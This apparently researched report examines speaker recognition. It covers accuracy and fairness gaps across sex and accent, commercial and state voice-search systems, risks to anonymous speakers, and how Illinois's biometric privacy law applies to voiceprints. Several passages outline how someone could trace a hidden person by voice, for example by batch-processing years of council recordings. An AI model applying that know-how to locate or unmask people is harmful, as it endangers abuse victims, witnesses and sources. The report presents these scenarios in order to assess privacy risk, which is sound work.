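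*A Study on Bias and Fairness In Deep Speaker Recognition* (Hajavi and Etemad, 2023) reported more hopeful results. It tested five network designs and five training losses, and the more sophisticated designs came closer to meeting three formal definitions of fairness across gender and nationality. The choice of loss also made a considerable difference. But on trials involving different accents and dialects, *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) measured equal error rates of about 20% to 22% for some of the best public encoders, including ReDimNet2. A system similar to its top performer had an error rate of 0.14% on a standard VoxCeleb test. The accent trials are much harder, but these figures don't compare error rates between accents.

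Noise might widen the gap in error rates between men and women. Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *InterBias-SV*, analysed results from 12 encoders on Common Voice. In clean speech, the equal error rates for men and women differed by an average of 0.9 percentage points. Across nine combinations of noise type and level, the average gap ranged from 1.2 to 4.9 points. In clean speech, nine encoders had higher error rates for one sex and three had higher error rates for the other.

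Part of the increase may come from the sample sizes. The clean tests used 5,000 pairs for each sex and the noisy ones only 555. If the true error rate were 10% for both sexes, chance alone would still produce an average gap of roughly 1.4 points in samples of 555. Kamel and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn against using their results to certify a system as fair. They also point out that equal error rates are calculated at a separate threshold for each group, so they don't measure how the groups would compare at a shared one. That warning also applies to the comparison of ECAPA-TDNN and ReDimNet.

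### What repairs cost

A simple fix is to give each group equal weight in training. Estevez and Ferrer did this for the part of the software that turns embeddings into scores, leaving the encoder unchanged. This change, combined with a scoring method that adapts to recording conditions, reduced the false match rate for Indian accents from 8.63% to 0.51%, compared with 0.26% for US accents. But the miss rate for Indian accents rose from 5.58% to 10.8%, compared with 7.64% for US accents. Overall performance on the well-represented accents did not decline.

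The method needs training examples from each group. When Estevez and Ferrer removed Indian speakers from the balanced training data, performance on Indian accents returned to its original level. A developer would therefore have to know in advance which groups' voices people will search for, and collect enough recordings from each group.

Qu and colleagues changed the encoder instead. Their system splits voice features between two branches, one for identity and one for sex, and uses only the identity branch for matching. Training also penalises the encoder if speakers of one sex are harder to identify than speakers of the other. On the hardest VoxCeleb test, the system lowered the equal error rate from 2.62% to 2.25% and reduced a measure of inequality between the sexes from 0.10 to 0.07, where zero means equal error rates. Inequality fell from 0.11 to 0.05 on the random pairs. It rose from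 0.16 to 0.26 on the test with 40 speakers, but a sample that small is weak evidence either way.

Improving fairness did not reduce accuracy in that experiment, since the repaired encoder was more accurate than the ordinary one on all three tests. A common alternative, which only trains the encoder to hide the speaker's sex, made inequality slightly worse on two tests and did not change it on the third.

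Another option is to set a separate threshold for each group, as in the example with A and B. Jain and Wang (2021), in *Inclusive Speaker Verification with Adaptive thresholding*, found that setting thresholds by gender or age reduced wrongful rejections for some groups at the same false match rate. Hutiri and Ding calculated that every group in their audit would do at least as well with its own threshold, and that women would gain more than men.

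A bank may already know a customer's age and sex, but someone searching a podcast archive usually doesn't know these details about a speaker, so the software would have to infer them from the voice. The tests of audio language models showed that such guesses are good for gender but poor for age and accent. The software would also have to label every speaker by sex or origin, which would create sensitive information that the archive did not hold before.

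### Being wrongly matched and being easily found

A false match can harm two people. If software links an anonymous podcast guest who admits to benefit fraud with a named speaker at a council meeting, the speaker may be accused of the fraud, and the guest's story is attached to the wrong name. People in a group with a high false match rate are falsely matched more often, especially when the gallery contains many others like them. Suppose a searcher compares an Indian man's voice with those of 600 other Indian men. At the 0.5% rate that Hutiri and colleagues measured, the formula for repeated comparisons gives a 95% chance of at least one false match. At the average rate of 0.1%, the chance would be 45%. The share of matches that are wrong also depends on the base rate.

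A correct match can be harmful too. If the software recognises Ruth's voice reliably, nobody will mistake her for another woman, but a stranger can find her podcast and her old workplace video. People in a group with a low miss rate are the easiest to track across an archive, so better software leaves them with less obscurity.

Some groups bear the burden of being both wrongly matched and correctly identified more often than others. At the threshold used in Hutiri and Ding's audit, UK women had nearly eight times the false match rate of US men and only 62% of their miss rate.

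Whether a miss is harmful depends on the use. Hutiri and Ding mention a Mexican service that lets pensioners prove by telephone that they are still alive. A miss there could mean a tiring journey to an office, whereas a miss in a podcast search leaves the speaker unidentified. Reducing misses for older women therefore helps them collect their pensions but also makes them easier to track. Software that disguises voices may also hide some groups less well than others.

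Equalising error rates removes group B's extra risk of false accusation but not the surveillance. With the shared threshold in the example, 10,000 comparisons between strangers in each group would produce about 241 false matches, 228 of them in group B. Separate thresholds would reduce the total to about 124, split evenly. But if the software also compared two recordings of each person in a set of 2,000, half from each group, it would link the recordings of about 1,976 people with the shared threshold and about 1,988 with separate thresholds.

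## Who searches public recordings by voice, and who is put at risk?

Companies sell tools that recognise people by voice in podcasts and council meetings, and police and intelligence agencies use similar tools on phone calls and social media. The public cannot use most of these tools, so for now the risk to Ruth depends largely on who is looking for her.

### Podcasts and council meetings

Audioscrape, a search engine for spoken audio, comes closest to the podcast index imagined earlier. The company says its catalogue has 41 million podcast episodes, but it has not transcribed most of them. It has transcribed over 200,000 hours of podcasts, council meetings and court arguments. That is less than 1% of the 31 million hours estimated earlier for the full podcast catalogue.

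Audioscrape says it has identified over 80,000 speakers. Once a voice has been enrolled, its software can identify the speaker by name in later recordings. If Audioscrape covers Ruth's town, which it may not, it could enrol her from the council meeting.

Some of the identifications look wrong. One Audioscrape page, labeled with only a first name, lists 2,089 appearances and one voice sample, but the passages seem to come from different people. The software may have grouped people by a name in the transcripts or matched voices to the sample too loosely. The confusion makes each person with that name somewhat harder to find, since a searcher would have to pick her out from the others. But a reader who trusts the page will think one person said everything on it. A single page doesn't show how accurate the identifications are across 80,000 speakers, and full names probably cause fewer mix-ups.

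Gossip's *Speaker Intelligence* makes a narrower claim. Gossip tracks what people say about brands in podcasts and videos, and its software recognises a returning voice "on any given source", such as one podcast or one YouTube channel. It puts each voice's remarks about a client's brand on a timeline. Gossip also plans to chart each speaker's tone, so that a client could notice a podcaster becoming less positive about its products. Such software would recognise a weekly host but would not connect Ruth's podcast with her colleague's video. That limit would be easy to remove, because embeddings from the same encoder can be compared across sources.

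Local broadcasters can also build their own small galleries. Cablecast's *Speaker Identification in MediaScribe* (2025) describes how an employee opens a past meeting, sees the transcript divided by speaker and attaches names to "known members of your community". The software then labels those people in live meetings and saves the labels with the recordings. Cablecast's stated aim, a more readable transcript, is reasonable. But a station could enrol Ruth after one visit, and its labels would probably be accurate because the gallery is small and the same residents keep coming back.

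CivicCast AI turns council meetings into podcasts and promises to identify "commissioners, staff, and public commenters by name". The company doesn't claim to match voices, so it may take the names from what people say at the meeting. But it publishes each episode on Spotify and Apple Podcasts within 24 hours, with a searchable transcript. Companies that index podcasts could then find a remark from the third hour of a council video.

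An individual can do much of this too. The blogger askthegame, in *I Built A Cross-Episode Speaker Memory*, describes a home-made system that runs ECAPA-TDNN on a local computer. It processed an episode in 14 seconds and, by the blogger's count, identified every known speaker. Another post, *Why I'm Still Not Using Deepgram for Speaker ID (Yet)*, gives a success rate of 87.9% across the podcast archive. The lower figure is probably the better guide, since an archive includes guests who speak only once.

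### Is there a PimEyes for voices?

The website PimEyes lets anyone upload a photograph of a face and get links to other pictures of it. No comparable public service is known that lets anyone upload a voice clip and search recordings of ordinary people.

A few services have some of the parts of a public voice search. *Who Do I Sound Like?* took voice samples from the public in 2018 but compared them only with celebrities' voices. SpeechLab (2026), a demonstration site at the University of Eastern Finland, accepts uploaded audio for speaker recognition. Its terms restrict it to research and education and forbid users to upload other people's personal data without consent. Audioscrape can name an enrolled voice, but that doesn't show that a visitor can search with a clip of a stranger.

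PimEyes gives some idea of what would happen if such a service opened. According to Biometric Update's *Pimeyes’ new tool will be able to search billions of faces* (2025), detectives used PimEyes to find Richard Burrows, a child abuser who had hidden from UK authorities for more than 27 years. They uploaded his mugshot and found a picture of him celebrating his retirement in Thailand. But the campaign group Big Brother Watch accuses the company of enabling stalking.

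Two Harvard students connected smart glasses to face search engines to warn people about the technology, and could find a stranger's name and home address in under two minutes. Over the next month, PimEyes received 53 enquiries from people who wanted to connect their own software to it, compared with seven in the whole previous year. The company has blocked more than 150 accounts for breaking its rules, but its director concedes that no platform can prevent all misuse.

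In 2025 PimEyes was preparing to search for faces in billions of online videos, which could make it easier to identify voices from the speakers' faces.

### Intelligence agencies

The Intercept (2018) described in detail how the US National Security Agency (NSA) matched voices, based on classified documents from 2004 to 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked. The agency had used automated speaker recognition since at least 2003. One memo concerns Ronald Pelton, a former NSA analyst who telephoned the Soviet embassy in 1980. The FBI recorded the call but could not identify the caller, and Pelton sold secrets for five years until a defector exposed him. By 2006, NSA software could match the old recordings of him to one another.

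Most of the documented searches used intercepted calls. When Iran's president visited New York in 2007, analysts obtained legal authorisation to target the phones of as many of the 143 Iranian delegates as they could. They filtered out silence, searched for keywords and used speaker recognition to find the conversations of important people, including the foreign minister. But the NSA also searched audio files posted online, using a voiceprint of the al-Qaeda leader Abu Musab al-Zarqawi to identify him. Someone trying to identify Ruth on the podcast would likewise compare a known voice sample with an online recording.

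The agencies soon found other uses for the technology. The memo about Pelton mentions applying it to the NSA's own workforce, to catch "the spy among us". The NSA's British partner, GCHQ, set up one system to follow people in the Afghan drug trade and later ran it on the phone traffic of a whole zip code to find more targets. When some targets in Yemen began disguising their voices, NSA technologists wrote software to detect altered speech, which found at least 80 examples in more than a million pieces of audio.

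Timothy Edgar, a former White House adviser, told The Intercept that speaker recognition can also protect privacy, because it lets analysts skip the calls of people they aren't looking for. It may protect those people from human listeners, but the software still has to analyse everyone's voice to identify which calls to skip. An agency that wants every call a person makes, from any number, also has a reason to collect more calls.

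The NSA documents are internal newsletters, which tend to celebrate successes. They also leave open whether the agency made voiceprints of ordinary Americans.

### Police searches of social media

The Speaker Identification Integrated Project (SIIP), a European research project in which Interpol took part, dealt with public recordings from the start. Its researchers built tools to collect audio from YouTube, Facebook, Twitter, LinkedIn and Google+. The *Final Report Summary* in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes a typical search as comparing about 1,000 listed voices with about a million social media files. Those billion comparisons would yield about 100,000 false matches at the earlier example's rate of 1 in 10,000. SIIP tried to reduce errors by combining several voice recognition programs with estimates of gender, age, language and accent.

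Accounts differ on what became of the project. The Intercept (2018) described a global audio database, with samples from YouTube and Facebook, that 192 law enforcement agencies could add to and download from. INTERPOL's *Speaker Identification Integrated Project (SIIP)* describes a research project that ran from 2014 to 2018 and mentions no working database.

According to the CORDIS summary, the project installed a complete system at participating police forces from Italy, the UK, Portugal and Germany. Idiap's *SIIP* (2017) describes a field test in Lyon where British and Portuguese police identified unknown speakers from social media or intercepted calls. CORDIS adds that officers used the test to work on real cases. But its summary calls wider uptake "unlikely in the short term" and notes that Interpol would need a mandate to run the exchange of voice data. Police could therefore do this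 kind of search by 2017, but there is no good evidence that the worldwide database ever went into service.

In China, police have collected voice samples directly from people. Human Rights Watch (2017) found that the government was building a national voice database and working with iFlytek, which made 80% of the country's speech recognition technology, on a pilot system to pick out targeted voices in phone conversations. It also found that in 2016 police in Xinjiang, where 11 million Uyghurs live, had bought equipment for collecting voices. One police station there reported that officers had monthly quotas for biometric collection. In 2022 Biometric Update described documents in which police in Zhongshan asked for facial recognition cameras that could also record voiceprints within 300 feet. The purchase requests and the pilot are better evidence of what the police wanted than of whether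 the systems worked, and it is unclear how far the national database has developed since.

### Prison calls

US prisons generally attribute a phone call to the owner of the identification number entered at the start. Prisoners can share, trade or steal these numbers, so companies sell voice recognition to check who is calling. LEO Technologies, a Texas company, launched Verus Voice AI in July 2026. The product builds voice identities across monitored calls and alerts investigators when a voice doesn't match the number entered, according to Biometric Update's *LEO Technologies extends prison surveillance from calls to voices, faces, and behavior*.

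The product can do more than catch borrowed numbers. Stan (2026) reported in *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers* that the company tells agencies they can upload a clip of any voice and "instantly search for matches across all conversations". On its website, LEO Technologies offers to identify speakers "even when they don't want to be identified". The public can't search these calls, but an investigator could upload a clip from anywhere, such as a podcast, and look for the speaker among people who talk to prisoners. The company says that qualified staff must review every finding before anyone acts on it. That review may catch wrong matches, but it doesn't limit whose voice an agency can look for.

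These systems affect people who have never been in prison. In 2019, Biometric Update's *Telmate provides corrections facilities with inmate and visitor face and voice biometrics* relayed a Filter magazine report that law enforcement was receiving voice and face data that Telmate, a prison communications company, had collected from prisoners and the people they talked to.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wants to do something similar with people it detains. Kimery (2026), in *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers*, reported that the agency was looking for a system that combines voice recognition, video analysis and detention records. Manríquez (2026), in *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees*, described the agency's 133 answers to questions from possible suppliers. ICE would build the voice profiles from millions of calls already in its archives,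 including the voices of relatives and others outside detention who may have answered years ago and can't undo having been recorded. It has not decided how long to keep the profiles. So far ICE has only asked companies for information, which doesn't commit it to buying anything.

### Voice matching in the public interest

In July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Investigators used voice comparisons to help identify the speakers in intercepted phone calls. According to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service, Ukraine's security service had tapped phone lines belonging to three of the suspects, Igor Girkin, Sergey Dubinskiy and Leonid Kharchenko, and made the first selection of relevant calls. Because the phone lines already suggested who was speaking, a voice comparison could start from a short list of candidates, which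 is far more reliable than searching a large archive.

Identifying a speaker doesn't establish what that person did. Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group's *Intercepted phone calls incriminate MH17 defendants and show extent of Russia's control* reported that specialists had found 12 published recordings authentic. It also cited a BBC report that a fourth suspect, Oleg Pulatov, had told his lawyers he recognised his voice. DutchNews.nl (2022) reported that the court still acquitted Pulatov because it found no evidence that he was involved in the decision to use the missile. It convicted the other three in their absence.

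The voice comparisons were one part of a large body of evidence and should not be credited with the convictions. The case is still a good model for using such comparisons, because the crime was grave, there were few possible speakers, and Pulatov had lawyers who could challenge the evidence before a judge. By contrast, someone misidentified in a podcast index may never learn of the error.

Voice search is also useful in archives, where the BBC and Dutch radio projects described earlier can find speakers whom no cataloguer listed. The City of Seattle's *Seattle Voices* is an online collection of old recordings in which residents testify about housing, a police shooting and the growing AIDS emergency. A historian could use voice matching to follow one activist through several hearings. The same search could identify someone who spoke about their own illness at a hearing decades ago and had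 no reason to think the recording would end up online.

Local reporters often need only what residents said at a meeting. *PublicSpeak* (2025) presents software that extracts these remarks for them from council recordings, and its developers evaluated it on 30,000 remarks from seven US cities. A reporter could use it to learn what residents said about a depot without learning which of them had been on a podcast.

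### The people most at risk

I found no case, in reporting on the systems described above, of a private person using voice search to trace a victim in hiding, a witness or a pseudonymous creator. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because someone working alone on a laptop would leave little for a reporter to find, and the target might never learn how the searcher had found them.

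*Anonymous interviewees* are easy to identify if the programme leaves their voices unaltered and the searcher has a short list of candidates. Suppose an employee criticises their company on a podcast without giving a name. The company needs only the episode and samples of its employees' voices, which it may already have from recorded video meetings. In a documented case, the NSA used the same method to search for spies among its own staff, though not on interviews. Trevor Timm of the Freedom of the Press Foundation warned in The Intercept that the agency could identify journalists' sources this way, but he presented this as a hypothetical.

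An abuser looking for a woman who is hiding from him may have years of her voicemails and home videos, but he lacks a recording from her new life. Without a public voice search engine, he would have to guess where she might have spoken. If he suspected three towns, he could download ten years of council meetings from each and process them on one graphics card in about a week. A false match would endanger another woman, since he might go looking for her instead. The nearest documented harm comes from data brokers, which already sell the addresses of people hiding from abusers, as *Brokering Safety* describes.

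Witnesses who testify under a false name depend on the court to disguise their voices or keep the recording private. Otherwise, an associate of the defendant could compare the testimony with social media videos of the people he suspects. Audioscrape's court recordings are probably less of a threat than they sound, because the speakers in court arguments are usually lawyers and judges. Prison phone systems may be more dangerous, because a corrupt employee with access to one could upload an informant's voice and find out which prisoner the informant had been talking to. Both scenarios are hypothetical.

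Pseudonymous podcasters and video makers publish hours of speech that a searcher can use. The searcher then needs one recording linked to the person's real name, such as a conference talk or a university debate. Without a large index, that recording is hard to find unless the creator has mentioned an employer or a home town. In a documented case, an agency identified al-Zarqawi's voice in online audio, but the NSA had a voiceprint of him and a particular reason to look.

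Residents who speak at public meetings are in Ruth's position, since the recording that names them is already public. They are also the only one of these groups for which companies openly sell the first step, enrolment. A station using Cablecast's software can enrol residents from past meetings. Cablecast describes using the labels only for the station's own recordings, and there is no sign that anyone has used them to search elsewhere. But if a council makes people state their name and address before they speak, a resident who doesn't want to leave a named voice sample has to send a letter instead.

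## When does United States law protect a voice in a public recording?

Whether someone can object to a voice search depends mainly on the state where she lives. Illinois has the strongest law. It lets residents sue companies that take their voiceprints without written consent, and it has no exception for public recordings. But it does not define "voiceprint", and courts are still deciding whether the word covers a speaker embedding.

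### What the Illinois Act requires

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008) protects voiceprints as "biometric identifiers", along with fingerprints, retina and iris scans, and scans of hand or face geometry. Legislators reasoned that a person can change a stolen social security number but not a biometric feature. The Act also protects information based on one of these identifiers if someone uses it to identify a person. It excludes photographs, signatures and physical descriptions such as height, but does not mention sound recordings.

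A private entity that handles biometric data has five main duties:

- publish a policy for destroying the data once the original purpose is satisfied, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first;
- before collecting the data, tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release, which can be an electronic signature;
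- never sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the data;
- disclose the data only with consent, to complete a financial transaction the person requested, or when a law, warrant or subpoena requires it;
- protect the data with reasonable care.

The ban on profiting has no exception for consent. A signed release lets a company keep someone's voiceprint, but not sell it.

The Act's definition of "private entity" includes any individual, so it covers one person with a laptop as well as a large company. The ACLU of Illinois' guide, *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)*, lists a bill that would have limited the Act to employers of more than five people, although one person can collect a voiceprint alone.

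The Act exempts state and local agencies, and their contractors while working for them. If Ruth lives in Illinois, her town could enrol her voice from a council meeting without asking, and a company that runs the software for the town probably could too. A company that monitors calls for a county jail would also have a good argument for exemption. The exemption would not protect a company that copied the recording of the council meeting for its own index. The Act also exempts financial institutions covered by a federal privacy law. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports that Meta, in a case about facial data, argued that having a financial services subsidiary exempts the whole company.

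### How courts count violations

A person can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or her actual losses if they are greater. She can also recover legal fees and ask for an injunction. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* in 2019 that she does not have to show any harm beyond the violation itself.

In 2023 the same court held in *Cothron v. White Castle* that every scan was a separate violation. Under that rule, a company that computed a voice embedding of one podcast host from each of 200 episodes could have owed the host $200,000 for negligence or $1 million for recklessness.

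Legislators changed this in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits one violation, and the person can recover at most once. The host could therefore recover $1,000 or $5,000 for the collection. The limit covers repeated disclosures only when they go to the same recipient, so a company that gave the host's voiceprint to 50 customers might still owe a separate amount for each. However, Reed Smith's *Seventh Circuit confirms retroactive application of BIPA's 2024 amendment* describes the limit as one recovery per person.

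The amendment did not say whether it covered lawsuits already filed. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that it does, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). Chief Judge Brennan reasoned that the amendment changed only the remedy, which made it "procedural" rather than "substantive", as Bloomberg Government's *Illinois’ Biometric Privacy Law Amendment Deemed Retroactive* (2026) explains. Reed Smith says the court also stressed that judges can choose whether to award these damages at all. Federal trial judges in Illinois must follow *Clay*, but the Illinois Supreme Court has final authority over state law and could disagree.

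*Clay* may also push individual plaintiffs out of federal court. Suing a company from another state there usually requires a claim worth more than $75,000, far above a single recovery of $5,000. Plaintiffs can still sue in state court, and a company that wins in one court system can sometimes be sued in the other. Amazon Web Services defeated a federal case about voice biometrics, but a federal judge refused to block a similar suit in an Illinois court, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon can’t block BIPA voice biometrics case even though federal case failed*.

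Class actions are still a serious threat to companies. In 2025 a federal judge in Illinois allowed people whose voiceprints Amazon had created to sue as a group. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire Episode 128* (2025) puts the number of Alexa users involved at about 1.18 million. If each user recovered damages once, Amazon could owe between $1.18 billion and $5.9 billion. The judge did not decide whether Amazon had broken the law.

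### When does a recording become a voiceprint?

In early 2020 Shannon Carpenter ordered food at a McDonald's drive-through in Lombard, Illinois, where software took the order. He sued, alleging that the software collected customers' voiceprints to understand their orders and recognise them when they returned. McDonald's replied that the software only identified what customers were ordering.

In *Carpenter v. McDonald's Corporation*, Judge Norgle (2022) cited a dictionary that defines a voiceprint as a pattern made by a machine that measures vocal sounds to identify a speaker. He also cited the Illinois attorney general's view that a voiceprint "is not the same as a simple recording of a voice". Norgle reasoned that no single characteristic, such as pitch, accent, age or gender, is a voiceprint, because none of them identifies one person. But he noted that software that understands an order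 analyses speech in a way that a tape recorder does not. He allowed the claim about collection to continue because Carpenter had plausibly alleged that this analysis produced a voiceprint. McDonald's argued that it must actually have identified Carpenter, but Norgle held that a voiceprint counts if it "merely could be used" to identify someone.

In its request for summary judgment, which asks a judge to decide a case without a trial, McDonald's (2023) argued that its system recognised speech but not speakers. Jones Day's *McDonald's obtains dismissal after moving for summary judgment on BIPA claims* (2023), written by the company's lawyers, reports that the two sides agreed to drop the case soon afterwards. No court therefore tested what the software did. The distinction seems sound, because software that only transcribes Ruth's podcast does not need to identify her voice, whereas a speaker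 encoder's only purpose is to tell voices apart.

The leading decision on strangers' data concerns faces, not voices. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends posted photographs of him there. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature detected faces in new photographs and turned each into a list of numbers called a face signature. It compared each signature with stored templates of the uploader's Facebook friends and deleted the signature within a fraction of a second of creating it. Facebook made templates only for its own users.

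In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Judge Nelson (2024) reasoned that a company can owe duties to people it has never dealt with, because the Act protects a "person's or a customer's" data. Nelson was writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and disagreed with a trial judge who thought it absurd to expect Facebook to get consent from every stranger in a photograph.

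Zellmer still lost, because Nelson held that an identifier must be able to identify someone, and Zellmer had not rebutted Meta's evidence that face signatures could not identify non-users. Zellmer had pointed out that a signature could predict age and gender. Nelson replied that knowing someone's gender only halves the number of candidates, and noted that the software had once matched Zellmer to a woman. A company that only guessed Ruth's age or income from her voice would probably not hold her voiceprint under Nelson's or Norgle's reasoning, even if it added the guesses to a file about her.

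Meta also stressed that nobody could turn a signature back into information about a face. That seems irrelevant, since software can match two lists of numbers without reconstructing either face. Facebook could use the signatures to find its own users, but it apparently could not identify Zellmer because it had no template of him to compare them with.

The same distinction could help a company that runs a voice index, but only for a while. Suppose the index holds an embedding from Ruth's podcast but no recording with her full name. The company could cite *Zellmer* and argue that it cannot identify her. Once it adds the council meeting, which includes her full name, it can identify her from the same podcast embedding. A company that keeps adding named speakers would struggle to show that the unnamed voices in its index are safely anonymous.

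### The Messenger case

Natalie Delgado, an Illinois Facebook user, sued Meta over its handling of voice messages, dictation and calls on Facebook and Messenger. Meta had patented a way to recognise users by voiceprint, and its privacy notice mentioned voice recordings "which may be used to identify you". In *Delgado v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), Judge Susan Illston of the Northern District of California found these facts enough to let the main claims proceed, although a patent does not show that a company uses the invention.

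Meta asked for summary judgment after the parties had gathered evidence. Illston refused in May 2026, and MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026) reports that she unsealed the decision on June 25. The fullest public account is *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg wrote for employers. Meta argued that it had never used Delgado's recordings to identify her or asked her to enrol a voice sample. Illston answered that the Act applies if Meta could identify Delgado, and that Meta might be able to do so without enrolment by using account links and software that estimates which records belong to the same person. She declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

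Meta then asked for permission to appeal immediately. It wanted a higher court to decide whether a recording counts as a voiceprint just because a company could convert it into other data that would help identify the speaker (MLex, *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints*, 2026). Illston refused in July, saying that *Zellmer* had already set the standard (MLex, *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints*, 2026). The case can now go to trial on what Meta's systems are able to do.

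Meta's objection has some force. Computing an embedding is so easy that, if the possibility of conversion is enough, almost any stored recording with a name attached might be a voiceprint. That would erase the distinction between a voiceprint and a recording. Under a narrower reading, the test would be what a company can do with the systems and data it already has. The law would then cover a company with a searchable index of voices but not a podcast host that only stores audio files. *Meta loses bid to end Illinois voiceprint suit over Facebook, Messenger audio* (Dinzeo, 2026) describes the factual dispute in similar terms.

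None of these decisions binds the Illinois Supreme Court. In *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, the law professor Goldman (2024) points out that the Ninth Circuit is not usually considered the leading expert on Illinois statutes, and that other courts may distinguish *Zellmer*.

### Embeddings and meeting transcripts

A case about Apple's assistant Siri comes closest to settling whether an embedding is a voiceprint. An Illinois state court allowed Siri users to sue as a group, according to Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026). The court described Siri as computing "biometric feature vectors," which can identify a speaker, from everything users say to it. A speaker embedding is one kind of feature vector, a list of numbers computed from a signal. The court has not yet ruled on the claims themselves, but if the users win at trial, it would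 be hard to argue that a stored speaker embedding is not a voiceprint.

Other plaintiffs say that diarization is enough. Devlin reports in *Microsoft Facing Class Action Lawsuit Alleging Teams Illegally Collects Voice Data* that five Illinois residents sued Microsoft in February 2026, alleging that Teams creates voiceprints when it works out who is speaking for its live transcripts. In the *Fireflies.ai Complaint* (2025), Katelin Cruz alleges that another participant in an online meeting turned on Fireflies, a note-taking program, which analysed her voice to attribute her remarks to her. Walmart and Zoom also face voiceprint suits filed in 2026. These are all allegations, and the companies may be able to show that their software works differently.

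Diarization is a difficult case because it doesn't name anyone, but many diarization programs compute embeddings that someone could save and use for a search. Whether the company keeps them should matter a good deal. Nelson left open whether creating a biometric identifier and deleting it almost immediately counts as collecting it. A transcription service would have a reasonable defence if it deleted its embeddings after each meeting, but not if it used them to recognise the same people in later meetings.

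### Does it matter that the recording was public?

BIPA makes no exception for data taken from public sources. The main test came in 2020, when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups sued Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photographs from public websites and sold face searches to police and others. Some of the groups represented sex workers and survivors of sexual violence, who had particular reasons to fear that strangers would identify them.

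In August 2021, a judge in Cook County, Illinois, refused to dismiss the case against Clearview, which had argued that nobody has a privacy interest in a photograph that anyone can see. The claim concerned the faceprints Clearview had extracted, not the photographs. By the same reasoning, Ruth let people hear her when she agreed to appear on a podcast, but she did not consent to a voiceprint. In the rap sheet case, the U.S. Supreme Court similarly distinguished scattered public records from a compilation of them.

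Clearview also relied on the First Amendment, comparing itself to a search engine and arguing that analysing public information and reporting the result is speech. The argument has some support in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the U.S. Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. The Cook County judge accepted that making faceprints deserves some protection because it is a step towards producing information. But she found that BIPA regulates how a company obtains biometric data, regardless of the company's message. Such a law must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary, and she held that BIPA does.

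In 2022 Clearview settled the case. It agreed to stop giving most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its database, and to stop giving police in Illinois access for five years. Because of the settlement, no higher court reviewed the ruling on free speech.

The ruling seems right for a company selling bulk searches of strangers, since Clearview could still have shown people the photographs. It is less convincing for a reporter. BIPA has no exception for journalism, so a reporter who wanted to use voice matching to identify a property developer in recordings of old council meetings would apparently need the developer's written release, which the developer would have good reason to refuse. The reporter could still compare the voices by ear, but this would take months for ten years of meetings. A court might well find that the First Amendment protects the reporter's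 use of voice matching even if it does not protect a commercial index.

A company based elsewhere can also argue that it did nothing in Illinois. In *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), the Illinois Supreme Court limited a consumer protection law to events that happen primarily and substantially in the state, and courts apply the same test to BIPA. Clearview, which was based in New York, made this argument, but the judge allowed the case to continue because the ACLU had alleged enough connection with Illinois. No single factor decides the test, and courts can consider where the person lives, where the recording came from and where the company did its work.

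Companies are less likely to avoid the Act through their terms of service. Meta's terms said that California law applied, but the Northern District of California applied Illinois law to Delgado's claims. The court reasoned that Illinois's protection for its citizens would otherwise disappear.

### An Illinois guest in a podcast index

Suppose Ruth lives in Illinois and recorded the podcast at home. A company in another state downloads the episode, computes an embedding of her voice and adds it to an index that customers pay to search. The company does not work for a government agency and is not a financial institution, so it is a private entity under BIPA.

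Downloading the episode probably does not violate the Act, because a recording alone is not a voiceprint. The embedding the company stores is very likely a voiceprint under the test in *Zellmer* and *Delgado* if the company also has a recording of the council meeting in which Ruth gives her name, because it can identify her by comparing the two. Whether the embedding is a voiceprint is less certain if the company has no named recording of her.

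The company needed Ruth's written release before it took the voiceprint. A form she signed for the podcast host would be enough only if it covered voiceprints and the company's use of them. The company cannot easily ask her, because it does not know who she is until it has matched her voice, and by then it has already broken the law. Nelson rejected a similar objection from Meta, noting that Illinois courts apply clear language even when the results are "harsh, unjust, absurd or unwise". An index's operator could ask podcasters to collect releases from their guests, or it could offer text search without taking voiceprints. It could not safely exclude only people from Illinois, since a voice does not reveal where the speaker lives.

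The company also needs a public policy for destroying voiceprints, but the Act's deadlines are hard to apply to a permanent search index. The three-year limit has no obvious starting date because Ruth has never interacted with the company, and a permanent index never finishes serving its purpose. Zellmer's claim about Facebook's missing policy failed in federal court because he could not show that it harmed him in particular. Illinois courts do not have to apply that federal rule, so Ruth might have a better chance there.

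Charging for searches creates another violation, even if the speaker consents. The Northern District of California dismissed Delgado's claim that Meta had profited from her voiceprint, because using data to improve a company's own technology was too remote from selling it. The court contrasted Meta with Clearview, whose customers paid to search a database of biometric data. A paid voice index looks much more like Clearview's business than Meta's use of the data.

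It is harder to say whether each search result discloses biometric data. A customer receives Ruth's name and a link to the podcast, but not the embedding. But the Act also covers information based on a voiceprint that someone uses to identify a person, and a result reading "this is Ruth" seems to fit that description. The company would reply that a name is not biometric. I know of no voice case that decides this question.

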